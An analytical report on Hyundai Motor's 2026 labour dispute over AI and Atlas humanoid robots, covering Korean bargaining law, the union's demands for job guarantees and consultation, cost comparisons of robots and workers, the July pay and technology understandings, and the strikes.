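Employers object to the part of the guidance that would help the union in the third case. The Korea Employers Federation wants parliament to exclude transfers that result from new plants or new technology from labour disputes, according to Financial News' *KEF* (2026). It argues that companies make these transfers to staff new operations, not to cut existing jobs, and that the transfers do not normally leave workers worse off. It calls adopting new technology "a routine managerial decision made to improve business efficiency". The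 federation warns that companies would lose much of their ordinary authority over staff if each such transfer could lead to a strike.

The federation also points out that a new plant needs experienced workers whom the company cannot easily recruit from outside, so the plant may be unable to operate if bargaining delays their transfer. This argument is serious for new factories, where a company has extra jobs to fill. It is weaker for robots in an existing plant, where the company may want to do the same work with fewer people and the workers have no new operation to join.

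Union groups object for the opposite reason. They say the guidance narrows bargaining too much and gives management more room to avoid talks, and they want the ministry to scrap it immediately, as Financial News' *Mandatory Bargaining Over 'n% Performance Bonuses' Not Allowed* (2026) reported. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions complained in particular about the rule on bonuses, which requires companies to bargain over a bonus set as a share of base pay but not over one set as a share of operating profit. The federation expects unions to bring new versions of the same claim every year.

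That rule also matters to Hyundai's union because it asked for 30% of net profit as bonuses in 2026. If the union cannot require talks about the number of robots, it could instead ask for shorter working hours, which are always a subject for bargaining, to spread the remaining work among more people.

Stronger bargaining rights may also encourage companies to automate. The Korea Times reported experts' concern that employers might install robots before the new law took effect, or decide that employing people had become too legally risky. Hyundai could not have installed Atlas in time, because the robot will not start factory work until 2028, but it could more plausibly be deterred from hiring by the legal risk. The newspaper cited industry estimates of 14 million won a year to maintain one Atlas and about 130 million won a year to employ a worker. Those figures leave out the price of the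 robot, but a gap that large would give Hyundai a strong reason to automate under the old law or the new one.

### What state mediation decides

State mediation deals with whether the two sides are deadlocked. Under the trade union act, a disagreement counts as an industrial dispute only when further voluntary bargaining is unlikely to resolve it. The Central Labor Relations Commission mediates and may propose terms, but cannot impose a settlement in an ordinary wage dispute.

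Lee reported that the suspension of mediation on 25 June 2026 gave the union the legal right to strike. The suspension did not oblige the company to accept any demand. It did not establish that robots were a lawful subject for a strike, because the disagreement over pay alone was enough to make this an industrial dispute.

Combining the AI demand with a pay claim gave the union some legal protection. When a strike has several aims, Korean courts judge it by the main one. To challenge the 2026 strikes over the AI demand, Hyundai would have had to show that it mattered more to the union than pay and its other demands. The union will face a greater risk if it asks for a veto over robots when the collective agreement next reopens. If a veto became the main demand, the commission could issue administrative guidance instead of suspending mediation, and the company would have a better case that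 any strike was unlawful.

### Whether Hyundai must bargain with its subcontractors' workers

Robots could also affect subcontract workers at Hyundai's plants, who are not Hyundai employees and take no part in its wage talks with the union. In early June, the union asked Hyundai to put these workers' problems on the agenda and to accept responsibility for them if the state recognised the company as their employer. Hyundai refused, arguing that the workers were not a party to the talks.

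Under the old law, the company would have had a strong case. On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Korea dismissed a union's appeal in a similar case involving a shipbuilder (*2018다296229 단체교섭청구의 소*, 2026). Financial News (2026) identified the shipbuilder as Hyundai Heavy Industries (HHI). The union had asked for talks on behalf of subcontractors' workers five times in April and May 2016, and the shipbuilder had refused because it did not employ them. The court held that under the old law, a company had a duty to bargain only if it had an employment contract with the workers, but noted that the new definition of an employer could be wider.

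The Korean Metal Workers' Union tested the new definition at Hyundai Motor by demanding direct talks for workers at the carmaker's subcontractors, 1,675 of whom were union members, according to Herald Business' *Ulsan labor panel fails to reach verdict after May 20 first hearing*. An employer that receives such a demand has to post a notice of it so that other unions can join the talks, but Hyundai declined to do so. Ten subcontractors' unions then asked the Ulsan Regional Labor Relations Commission to correct this, as 조 (2026) reported in *울산지노위, 현대차 사용자성 인정*. The case became a test of whether Hyundai was the workers' employer for bargaining purposes.

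The commission ruled for the unions on 15 June, after two earlier hearings had ended without a decision. The Investor's *First major test of 'Yellow Envelope' law broadens employer responsibility* described Hyundai as the employer of only "some subcontracted workers" for bargaining purposes. The commission expected the company to bargain directly with canteen workers but not with dealership sales staff, according to Edaily's *"현대차, 구내식당 직교섭 하라"던 노동당국…"대리점 영업사원은 교섭의무 X"* (2026). In July, the metal workers' union accused the commission of siding with Hyundai and ignoring the purpose of the new law.

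The regional ruling can be appealed. By 17 June, parties across the country had taken 27 cases about employer status to the central commission, according to an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). If the central commission confirms that a company is an employer, the company must begin the bargaining process, and refusing may be an unfair labour practice. The courts may then have to decide. In July, Shin & Kim's *'근로조건 영향 없는' 경영상 결정은 교섭 대상 아니다?* (2026) noted that the dispute over employer status was already moving to the courts.

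Even if Hyundai were recognized as an employer, it would not have to bargain over every consequence of using robots. Shin & Kim noted that, outside parts of the public sector, commissions had told most client companies to bargain with subcontractors' workers at least over matters such as safety and the working environment. Subcontract workers who shared a warehouse with Atlas could therefore have a good claim to talks about safety. They would find it harder to claim talks about their jobs, because Hyundai could argue that the subcontractor decides whom to employ. The unions could answer that the subcontractor has no choice once Hyundai gives the work to a robot.

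## From the January warning to a formal demand

The union demanded less in the 2026 wage talks than it had in January. In its 22 January newsletter, it told the company that no robot could enter a plant without an agreement. In the talks, it asked for jobs and working conditions to be guaranteed when AI is introduced and, according to a Korean press account, for consultation beforehand. The company could have accepted those terms and still installed Atlas, but it made no offer on them before the talks broke down on 12 June. Its negotiators argued that existing laws protected workers and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect jobs.

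### The newsletter

The union published its warning in a newsletter 17 days after Hyundai Motor Group presented Atlas in Las Vegas. 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*, quoted the newsletter at length. The union treated robots and overseas production as one grievance because it believed the company was pushing both through without labour's agreement. It predicted a shock to employment if robots entered production. The Asia Business Daily quoted a harsher line from the same statement, in which the union said Atlas was unwelcome to workers "no matter the circumstances".

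The complaint about overseas production was the more immediate one. The union wrote that two of the Korean plants were short of work, which put jobs there at risk, and it blamed the company for moving production to the Metaplant in Georgia. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat* (2026) reported the same complaint and said the Georgia plant would be able to build 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028. American tariffs give Hyundai a reason to build there whether or not it uses robots.

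A veto over robots in Korea would not protect jobs that moved to Georgia, but a job guarantee might if it covered jobs lost to relocated production as well as those lost to machines on workers' own production lines.

The union also commented on Hyundai's share price, writing that the company mainly made and sold cars but had become the third most valuable in Korea because investors now saw it as a robot and physical AI company. The Asia Business Daily quoted the union as saying, "We don't know whether to laugh or cry." The plan that worried members had made shareholders richer, and some members were shareholders themselves because the 2025 pay deal had included shares.

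### Three workers against one robot

The union argued that covering 24 hours takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year at an average salary of 100 million won, while a robot costs only its upkeep after purchase. The union called this a good justification for capitalists who want to maximise profit in the long run.

The passage 김 quoted doesn't give a price for the robot, but estimates are available elsewhere. Asia Economy put the initial cost of building an Atlas at $140,000, or about 217 million won at the exchange rate in Lee's June report. In January, the Korea Times cited industry estimates of 14 million won a year for maintenance. If one robot did the work of three people, it would pay for itself in about nine months.

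The argument depends mostly on that "if", because a robot that works at half a person's speed, or stands idle for part of the day, replaces fewer people. The first Atlas robots start work in 2028, so nobody can yet measure how long one lasts in a car plant. The table below uses working lives of five years and two years. It shows the yearly cost, in millions of won, of enough robots to match three workers over 24 hours, at the early production cost. The speeds and running times are illustrative assumptions.

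| Speed compared with a person | Share of the 24 hours worked | Robots needed | Yearly cost, five-year life | Yearly cost, two-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 57 | 122 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 72 | 153 |
| 50% | 80% | 2.5 | 143 | 306 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 | 229 | 489 |
| 30% | 60% | 5.6 | 318 | 679 |

The three workers cost 300 million won in every row of the table. A robot that lasts five years has to do about a fifth of their combined work to be cheaper than they are, and one that lasts two years has to do about two fifths. So the union was right over a wide range of assumptions, though slow or fragile early robots could lose money. If the production cost falls to $30,000, as Asia Economy expected at high volumes, the slowest robot in the table would be cheaper than the workers even if it lasted only two years.

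The choice of 24 hours matters as much as the price. A robot that feeds parts to an assembly line is useful only while the line runs, unless it can prepare parts in advance. On a line with two eight-hour shifts, the pattern that Hyundai and the union spent years negotiating, a robot working at human speed would replace at most two workers, so its cost should be compared with 200 million won in wages. If the plant ran around the clock all week, the union's figure would be too low, because covering 168 hours takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

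The comparison also omits costs on both sides. Salary is only part of the cost of employing a worker. The estimates in the Korea Times put the full cost at about 130 million won a year. The robot figures leave out installation, safety equipment, the people who train and supervise the machines, and the output lost when a broken robot stops a line. They also count only what the group spends to build an Atlas, and the carmaker might pay Boston Dynamics more than that.

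The most important omission is that Hyundai saves 300 million won only if it stops paying three salaries. If it moves the three workers to other jobs and keeps them until they retire, it pays for both the robot and the workers, unless those jobs would otherwise have gone to new hires. A strong job guarantee would therefore weaken the financial case for robots even without banning any.

The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, a reporter's column from June, argued that every stoppage would give management another reason to automate. Lee estimated that 16 hours of partial strikes in 2025 cost Hyundai about 400 billion won, enough to build roughly 1,800 Atlas robots at the early cost. The robots would prevent such losses only if they could run the line without the strikers. For some years, the group plans at most to have robots sort parts while people assemble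 the cars, and a line like that would still stop when the people walked out.

### How the company and the government responded

Hyundai did not immediately comment on the letter, according to Reuters. In its 5 January release presenting the robots, which Boston Dynamics (2026) published, the group had already described them as "created to assist and collaborate with individuals". This description does not indicate how many people the company will need.

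In *AI robots to bring 'employment shocks,' Hyundai Motor's South Korea union warns*, Yoo (2026) called the warning the first clear sign of resistance to AI by a major union in South Korea, which wants to lead the world in developing and using the technology.

In February, the labour ministry took a position on the underlying question in its guidance on the Yellow Envelope Act. The lawyer 김 (2026) noted in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* that the guidance excluded business decisions themselves, such as investments and mergers, from collective bargaining.

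The union finalized its wage demands in April, after the February guidance. If it had kept the January wording, the company could have cited the ministry and refused to discuss the demand. A demand about jobs and working conditions was harder to refuse. The guidance may have influenced the union's wording, though the union had another good reason to ask for job guarantees, which are worth more to members than control over machines.

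### The wording of the demand

Union delegates finalised the demands on 16 April at a meeting in Ulsan. The AI item got little attention at first. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026) led with the bonus of 30% of net profit, worth 3.1 trillion won, and listed more than ten demands from the meeting without mentioning the AI item. On the eve of the talks, Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026) mentioned "demands related to AI and humanoid robot development" at the end of its list.

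Lee reported the item as "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations* (Choi, 2026) used almost the same words. Neither version gives the union a right to refuse a robot. Lee said the members wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions.

*현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026), published later, on 3 August, gives the fullest Korean description of the demand. The company would have to consult the union before introducing AI or robots, and guarantee employment and working conditions affected by the technology. The Korean term for the first requirement is 사전 협의, prior consultation. In January the union had instead written 노사 합의, an agreement between labour and management, which would give it a veto that consultation does not.

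설 was paraphrasing the demand, and a reporter could confuse two such similar words, but other evidence supports the same reading. The union asked for joint discussions when the item came up in June. Financial News reported that Kia's union demanded "mandatory consultations" on new technologies and machines, along with a guarantee of total employment. Together, the reports describe a demand for a job guarantee and a duty to consult, but not for a veto.

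English-language reports made the two positions hard to tell apart. For the January warning, the Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval* used "approval" in its headline, "agreement" in its summary and "consultation" in its opening sentence. Reuters wrote of robots "without union approval" and then quoted the condition of a labour–management agreement. "Approval" is a fair word for the January position, since an agreement needs the union's assent, but "consultation" is too weak. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) kept closest to the Korean with "an agreement between the union and management".

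Reports on the wage demand make the opposite error. Financial News wrote in May of "efforts to block" AI and robots, which fits the January newsletter much better than a request for guaranteed jobs. A reader who followed only such reports would think the strikes were about a veto, and would judge the August settlement against a demand the union doesn't appear to have made in bargaining.

### How much a guarantee would cover

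The guarantee was the more valuable half of the demand, because consultation alone would have added little. The law already requires Hyundai to discuss new machinery in the labour-management council. A clause negotiated with the union could go further by setting a notice period or listing the documents the company must hand over, but the reported wording does neither.

The value of the employment guarantee depends on whether it protects individual workers or the number of jobs. Suppose robots cut the workers needed on a line from 300 to 285. If the guarantee protects individuals, the company must find the other 15 people work on terms no worse than before, but it can leave their posts empty when they retire. If it protects the number of jobs, the company must keep hiring replacements and may never save on wages. Hyundai could probably accept the narrower promise, which resembles the partial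 consensus on attrition that the employment stability committee reached in 2019, but the broader one would remove much of the reason to buy robots.

Other demands on the union's list sought broader protection for jobs and income. The union wanted the company to hire regularly to replace workers lost to natural attrition, and to raise the retirement age in step with the state pension, up to 65, which would slow that attrition. It also asked for shorter hours without more intense work, so that the remaining work would be shared among more people. The Asia Business Daily linked the proposed full monthly salary system to robots too, because production workers on hourly pay would lose income if automation cut their hours. These demands can affect what the company would gain from Atlas even if they don't mention it.

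### The eighth round, on 4 June

Bargaining opened on 6 May, and the two sides took up AI as a central item at the eighth round. Herald Business reported that this round took place on a Thursday, and *Hyundai Motor CEO cites Toyota union as labor talks heat up* (Jung, 2026) reported that the ninth took place on Friday 5 June, so the eighth was on 4 June.

The union asked for joint discussions to prepare for job insecurity caused by AI and told the company that AI "must not be used as a means to replace workers". The company could hold discussions without giving up anything. A ban on replacing workers goes further, but it would be difficult to apply because the company could present Atlas as a way to reduce physical strain even if it needed fewer workers afterwards. To enforce a ban, the two sides would have to agree on a measurable standard, such as the number of workers on a line before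 and after the robots arrive.

The company replied that current laws, including the AI Basic Act and the Personal Information Protection Act, contained sufficient safeguards, and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment.

### What the two laws cover

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, by coincidence the date of the union's newsletter. It applies mainly to companies that develop AI or supply products and services that use it. These companies must, for example, tell users that they are dealing with AI and manage the risks of systems the act classes as high-impact. That class includes systems used to make important judgments about people, such as in hiring, so it could cover a system that ranked job applicants at Hyundai. The hiring category would not cover a robot that sorts car parts, because its work does not involve judging people.

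The act requires the government to draw up a national AI plan every three years, which must address the changes AI brings to areas of society including labour. This requirement does not oblige employers to keep, retrain or consult anyone.

The Personal Information Protection Act lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and in some cases refuse it, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. That would help a worker whom software had selected for dismissal, but not one whose job disappeared because managers had bought a robot. If Hyundai recorded identifiable workers to train its robots, the Act would also require it to have a legal basis for using the recordings.

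The company's answer therefore works for some uses of AI but does not address the one that worried the union most. Both laws have some bearing on software that evaluates staff, assigns tasks and draws up rosters, but neither stops an employer from replacing people with machines.

Hyundai could have cited a more relevant statute, the Labor Standards Act, which allows layoffs for business reasons only if the company has an urgent need, tries to avoid them, selects people fairly and consults the workers' representative in advance. But Hyundai had been shrinking its workforce through retirement. Leaving retirees' posts empty is not dismissal, so even this stronger law does not guarantee the number of jobs.

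### Whether the effects were too early to predict

The company was partly right that predictions were premature, since a precise job forecast in June 2026 would have been guesswork. The company had published no plan for Atlas in Korea, and because the robot had not yet done any production work, there was little evidence of how many people it could replace.

The union was not asking for a precise forecast. The experts' 2019 forecast had also been uncertain, and the two sides had still used it in their talks. The group had told investors only weeks earlier how many robots it meant to use at Hyundai and Kia sites. The number of robots is not the number of jobs lost, but managers could at least have used their robot plans to give the union an estimated range of job losses, along with their assumptions about the robots' speed and running time.

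Hyundai gives up little by guaranteeing jobs if it expects few losses, but if it thinks the losses could be large, the union has good reason to want a guarantee early, before the investment is made and the union's bargaining position weakens. Hyundai's best reply would have been that a guarantee with no end date could keep it from cutting jobs in a sales slump unrelated to robots. Limiting the guarantee to job losses from automation would meet part of that objection, but the two sides would then argue over what had caused each loss.

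### From the ninth round to the breakdown

At the ninth round the next day, Choi Young-il, the company's chief executive, objected that these were wage talks and that the two sides should review the separate demands "in line with that purpose". He did not single out AI, but his objection applied to that demand more than to most others, since a lasting rule on technology fits better in the collective agreement than in a wage deal.

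Choi Young-il also praised Toyota's union for preparing for the future. Jung reported that Toyota's management and union had met four times that year to discuss how the company could survive rapid change in the industry, and that the union's leader had promised to raise productivity. The comparison was meant to make Hyundai's union look greedy over bonuses. But it also partly supported the Hyundai union's position on AI, because the union had asked for joint discussions about the future one day earlier and been told that the law was sufficient.

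The demand at Hyundai became part of an industry-wide campaign on 10 June. The Korean Metal Workers' Union, the Hyundai union's parent organisation, announced that it would call a general strike on 15 July unless employers responded to its demands, including job guarantees in the transition to AI and direct bargaining for subcontractors' workers, as 권 reported.

Two days later, Lee Jong-cheol declared the talks broken down and complained that management had had more than a month to review the list. Choi reported no separate counterproposal on AI, so the company's position on the item was still the one it had given on 4 June. Lee Jong-cheol kept the employment stability committee open, so the union could still raise the issue of robots there while it prepared to strike.

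## The July understandings on future technology and monthly pay

Hyundai and the union made progress on two issues related to robots in early July 2026, days before the first strike on 13 July. They nearly agreed on a special pact on the industry's transition, under which the company would consult the union on subjects from AI to electric vehicle plants. On 8 July they agreed to study a full monthly salary system, which would keep a production worker's pay steady when working hours fall.

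Neither understanding gives the union a veto over robots. Korean press accounts of the future technology pact do not mention robots, and whether it was signed is unconfirmed. The monthly pay agreement commits Hyundai to a study, and the company denied within days that it had agreed to anything more.

### What the special pact covers

Talks resumed on 2 July with the twelfth round. The company made its first full offer of the year (양, 2026, *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*). It proposed raising monthly base pay by 79,000 won, just over half of the 149,600 won the union wanted, and offered a bonus of 350% plus 9 million won and ten shares. At the thirteenth round, on 6 July, it added smaller improvements, such as in-house certificates for technical skills and better allowances for hot or hazardous work. The union rejected the offer as far below what its members expected.

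The two sides were much closer on future technology. 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported on 6 July that they had nearly agreed on a special pact covering AI adoption, electric vehicle plant operations, in-house batteries and the hydrogen fuel cell business. A day later, 양 listed four points on which the sides had reached a common view.

| Subject | Reported commitment | Korean term |
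|---|---|---|
| New technology such as AI and batteries | Respond jointly | 공동 대응 |
| Core parts for electrified vehicles | Pursue in-house production | 내재화 추진 |
| New businesses and staffing | Consult | 협의 |
| Ulsan electric vehicle factory | Equip every line to build electrified vehicles by 2027 | 생산체계 구축 |

As the last two columns show, the commitment on the Ulsan factory has a deadline and a result that anyone can check, while the promise to "respond jointly" to AI has neither. That promise also leaves open what happens if the company and the union want different responses.

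### Consultation without consent

The Edaily headline uses 협의 (to consult) for AI, batteries and plant operations, while 양 used it only for new businesses and staffing. In both accounts, the company would have to consult the union but would not need its agreement, which the January newsletter had demanded for robots.

The pact therefore resembles the consultation half of the union's demand on AI. The list omits the other half, a guarantee of jobs and working conditions. It also omits the union's June position that AI must not be used to replace workers, and it specifies no notice period or documents that the company must hand over.

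The pact could still add to what the law requires. By law, the labour-management council must already discuss new machinery, but managers may have chosen the machine and the line before it does. Talks about new businesses and in-house parts would begin earlier, while the company is still deciding what work its Korean plants will do.

Consultation on staffing might also help the union demand bargaining later, because a detailed staffing plan counts as evidence under the labour ministry's September guidance. To avoid this, managers could keep their plans vague for as long as possible.

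The company was less accommodating on hiring, where a commitment would have cost it more. The union wanted a guarantee of new recruits as production of electrified vehicles expanded. According to 양, management answered that hiring had to stay flexible because of automation and productivity. A month earlier it had told the union that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment. Management could have been unsure of the size of the effect and still wanted room to adjust, so the two positions are compatible. But the July answer shows that it already expected automation to influence how many people it would hire.

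### Whether the pact would apply to robots

The union could argue that Atlas counts as "new technology such as AI". Hyundai's use of the term "physical AI" for AI that acts through machines would support that argument. The company could reply that the pact lists AI, batteries and fuel cells, and that the negotiators would have named robots if they had meant to include them, particularly after a public dispute about robots in January.

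The staffing commitment is similarly ambiguous. The Korean phrase, 신사업 전개 및 인력 운영 협의, can mean consultation on new businesses and on staffing in general, or only on new businesses and the staff they need. The broader reading would require the company to consult the union before Atlas took over work on an existing line at Ulsan. The narrower one might not, because sorting parts for a car that Hyundai already builds is not a new business.

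The electric vehicle factory at Ulsan, which Hyundai Motor Group scheduled to begin operating in the fourth quarter of 2026, shows why the definition matters. In December, *현대차 울산EV공장 로봇이 차체 나르고 AI가 흠집 잡는다* (권, 2026) described driverless carriers and mobile robots that move parts around the factory, 546 robots that assemble car bodies, and an AI system that looks for flaws. If the pact covered only software, it would apply to the inspection system but not to the robots that carry parts. Those robots are not humanoids, but their work is close to what Atlas will do first in Georgia.

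The commitment to equip that factory's lines could protect jobs more directly than talks about AI. The target is for production of "xEVs", electrified vehicles that usually include hybrids. A factory that can also build hybrids would have other work if demand for battery cars is weak. This matters to the workers from Ulsan Plant 1, who have priority for places there while their own plant is rebuilt. The commitment does not include how many people the lines will need.

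How much in-house parts production helps the union depends on whether "in-house" includes Hyundai Motor's affiliates. In June the company wanted to move transmission work from Ulsan to Hyundai Transys, another company in the group. If battery or motor production went to an affiliate in the same way, Hyundai could describe the work as in-house while the jobs went to people outside the union.

### Whether the two sides signed it

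Edaily reported that the two sides' positions had moved close together (의견 접근). 양 went a little further, writing that they had agreed on some of the union's demands in this area. Neither press account describes a signed document. If the pact was part of the wage deal, it needed the members' approval in August.

*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reported that the tentative agreement of 25 August included a joint response to the introduction of new technology, so at least one element of the July understandings seems to have survived. The main ratified terms in NewsTomato's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과금 400%+1270만원* (2026) do not include a special pact. The negotiators may have signed the July text separately, put parts of it into the wage deal or left some of it out.

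Hyundai and the union also made a special agreement on future businesses in 2023, so this kind of document would not be new. A court or labour commission would find little to enforce in a promise to respond jointly to AI.

### How robots can cut pay without cutting jobs

A production worker at Hyundai earns base pay plus allowances for overtime, night work and special duty (mostly weekend shifts). If Atlas took over some of the night and weekend work, the worker could keep the job but earn less. According to the union, variable pay makes up 30% to 40% of a production worker's annual income (표, 2026, *로봇이 바꾸는 월급봉투…현대차 '완전월급제' 저울질*).

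That range may overstate how much pay depends on hours. An expert in the same article counted performance bonuses as variable pay, but those depend on the company's results. If the union's figure includes them, automation puts less than 30% to 40% of a worker's income at risk. Automation could also raise the bonuses by making the company more profitable.

The example below uses illustrative figures to show how an imaginary worker's monthly pay changes as hours fall. Base pay is 4.2 million won a month, or 20,000 won an hour, and overtime and weekend hours earn 30,000 won. Night hours fall within the normal shift and earn an extra 10,000 won each, the 50% premium that Korean law requires. Robots then take over part of the work outside normal daytime hours. Amounts are in won per month.

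| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | 4,200,000 | 4,200,000 |
| Overtime | 900,000 (30 hours) | 300,000 (10 hours) |
| Night premium | 400,000 (40 hours) | 200,000 (20 hours) |
| Weekend shifts | 600,000 (20 hours) | 240,000 (8 hours) |
| **Total under the current system** | **6,100,000** | **4,940,000** |
| Total if half of the old allowances become fixed pay | 6,100,000 | 5,520,000 |
| Total if all of the old allowances become fixed pay | 6,100,000 | 6,100,000 |

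Under the current system the worker loses 1.16 million won a month, or 19%, without being dismissed, demoted or transferred. A job guarantee would not prevent this loss unless it also protected pay. The union's demand for guaranteed "working conditions" might cover earnings, but the company could argue that nobody has a right to overtime.

The loss can also reduce the severance pay a worker receives at retirement. Legal severance pay in Korea is at least 30 days' average wages for each year of service, normally calculated from the last three months before the worker leaves. After 25 years, a drop of 1.16 million won a month would reduce severance by roughly 29 million won. Many Hyundai workers are close enough to retirement to be affected.

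The middle row is included because the union's proposal could end in a compromise. In *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, Lee (2026) wrote at one point that overtime and other allowances would move into fixed salaries, and at another that only "part of the variable pay" would. If half of the allowances become fixed, the worker in the example still loses 580,000 won a month. The system's protection will depend on the share that becomes fixed and the level of overtime that negotiators treat as normal. Setting the salary after robots have already reduced overtime could lock in the lower income.

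### What fixed pay would do to the case for robots

Fixed pay would change what Hyundai saves by using a robot. Under the current system, the fall in hours in the example saves the company almost 14 million won a year per worker. Maintaining one Atlas costs about the same, according to industry estimates. Adding the early production cost, spread over five years, brings the total to about 57 million won a year, so lower allowances for four or five workers would cover the robot even if all of them kept their jobs.

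If all the allowances became fixed, this saving would disappear, because the company would pay the same salaries for fewer hours. It would then have to recover the cost of a robot mainly by employing fewer people or building more cars.

Fixed pay protects the income of current workers, but it also gives the company more reason to save money by not replacing those who retire. The union would therefore benefit more from a monthly salary and a staffing commitment together than from either alone, but in July the company was offering to discuss only the salary.

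### The agreement of 8 July

The union had included full monthly pay in the demands it finalised in April. In an earlier survey of 562 union officers, 44% wanted to replace hourly pay with it, according to 표. That was the most common answer on pay reform, but officers may have different views from ordinary members.

At the fifteenth round, the company proposed a joint task force to discuss the new system and another of the union's demands, shorter hours without more intense work. The two sides agreed to commission a study. The task force would work out the details using the study's findings, consult an outside advisory panel and compare pay systems at foreign carmakers.

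표 attributed the company's openness partly to a wish to manage resistance to automation in advance. In this account, a higher share of fixed pay would ease workers' fears and let the company move faster towards physical AI. If that is right, management was preparing for the effects of robots in Korea although it had announced no plan to use Atlas there.

Some reports mistook the study for a decision to change the system. Hyundai rejected that reading on 13 July, as reported by 이 (2026) in *현대차 "완전월급제 도입 합의 아니다"…노사 공동연구만 합의*. A company official later told Lee that the two sides would examine a "future-oriented advanced wage system" in response to the union's proposal. That wording leaves room for the task force to recommend something other than full monthly pay.

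Reports also disagree about Hyundai's current pay system. Financial News and 표 described hourly pay that had lasted nearly 60 years, whereas Lee wrote that production workers moved to monthly salaries in 2012. The disagreement has little effect on the argument, because the union wants to make overtime and night allowances secure, and Lee added that these still depend on the hours worked.

The dispute over pay continued despite the study. On the same day, the union decided to hold two-hour partial strikes from 13 to 15 July, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor union to stage two-hour partial strikes daily* (2026).

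### Stable income against productivity

Kim Sung-hee, who heads a labour policy research institute, said both sides could gain. Korean manufacturing workers have traditionally had to work long hours to earn more. Fixed pay would give them a steadier income and make labour costs more predictable for the company.

Experts who spoke to Lee were more worried about output. Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering at Daeduk University, warned that workers might lose motivation if pay no longer seemed tied to performance. He wanted a fair way to measure hours and evaluate work in place before any change. Hwang Yong-yeon, head of labour policy at the Korea Enterprises Federation, argued that the main issue was how both sides could raise productivity once AI and robots were part of manufacturing.

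The motivation argument is weaker than it seems for an assembly line, because the allowances reward time worked rather than speed, and the line largely determines how many cars a worker helps to build in an hour. But replacing the allowances with a salary would remove the reward for accepting an extra shift, which is a serious problem for a company that depends on volunteers at weekends.

Car production rises and falls with demand, and Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive technology at Daelim University, told Lee that companies would lose much of their flexibility if fixed salaries absorbed overtime allowances. Hyundai currently pays for extra hours only in the months when employees work them. With fixed pay, it would bear that cost in quiet months too.

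Overtime in busy months could also become more expensive. Korean law bases overtime premiums on a worker's ordinary wage, which generally leaves out overtime pay. If the whole 6.1 million won in the example became ordinary wage, an additional hour of overtime would cost about 43,600 won instead of 30,000. The negotiators could try to avoid this by keeping a separate fixed overtime allowance, but they would have to agree on how many hours it covers and what the company pays for any extra hours.

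A fixed salary might also change the union's bargaining power. Its members were already refusing weekend work in early July, and under the current system they lose an allowance for each shift they refuse. With a fixed salary, they might lose nothing unless the agreement allowed deductions, so management would probably want a deduction rule before it accepted the change.

Yoo Il-ho of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry expected workers at smaller manufacturers to make similar demands if Hyundai adopted fixed pay. Many of those companies could not afford it as easily. This gives employers in general a reason for caution, but it is less relevant to whether the system would suit Hyundai. Both Yoo and Hwang represent business organisations.

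### A decision left for 2027

The task force is to draft the details before the two sides discuss a final plan in their 2027 collective bargaining, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사, 완전월급제 도입 윤관…노사 공동 TFT서 세부안 논의* (2026). This supports the expectation that the collective agreement will reopen that year. The two sides could then negotiate fixed pay and any new clause on robots together, a year before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

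The order of the work before then is less certain. Financial News reported that the study would come before the task force, but the Hyundai official quoted by Lee said the task force itself would study the reforms. The union would have more influence under the second arrangement, because its representatives could help decide what the researchers measure, including how much overtime the robots are likely to remove.

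The ratified terms that NewsTomato listed on 1 September do not mention monthly pay. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the study has begun. A long delay would favour the company if overtime fell in the meantime, because the negotiators would then probably base the fixed salary on shorter hours.

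## The strikes and how far robots drove them

Pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers did far more than robots to keep the 2026 strikes going. Robots were among the union's aims, since its demands included one on AI. But the two sides had found common ground on AI before the first walkout on 13 July, and the press reported no terms on robots in the offers the union rejected in July and August.

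### The vote of 24 June

*현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026) reported that 34,371 of the union's 39,668 members voted to strike, 2,977 voted against and 2,320 did not vote. Reports differ because the votes in favour were 86.65% of all members but 92% of the 37,348 who voted. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) mistakenly applied the 92% to all 39,668 members, which would have meant about 36,500 votes in favour.

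The lower percentage is the one that counts in law. The union needed 19,835 votes and got about 14,500 more than that.

Members voted on a single question, whether to take industrial action now that bargaining had broken down, and not separately on bonuses, the retirement age or AI. The result shows strong support for fighting over the whole list of demands, but not how many members would have given up pay over robots alone. The published summary of Stan's article describes the workers as "demanding a veto over the robots", a veto the union had claimed in January but does not appear to have sought in the wage talks. In the article itself, Stan wrote that much of the dispute looked traditional.

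### From two-hour stoppages to a full day

The union could legally strike from 25 June but waited to see what the company would offer. It called the first strikes on 8 July, after rejecting the company's third pay offer. On 13 July, the morning shift stopped work at 1:30 pm and the afternoon shift at 10:10 pm, each two hours early, according to *현대차 노조, 오늘부터 3일간 2시간씩 부분파업 돌입* (설, 2026). A week later, the union doubled the length of the stoppages.

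| Dates | Hours per shift each day | Total hours per shift | Hours of stopped lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 20–22 July | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 29–31 July | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 12–13 August | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 14 August | 6 | 6 | 12 |
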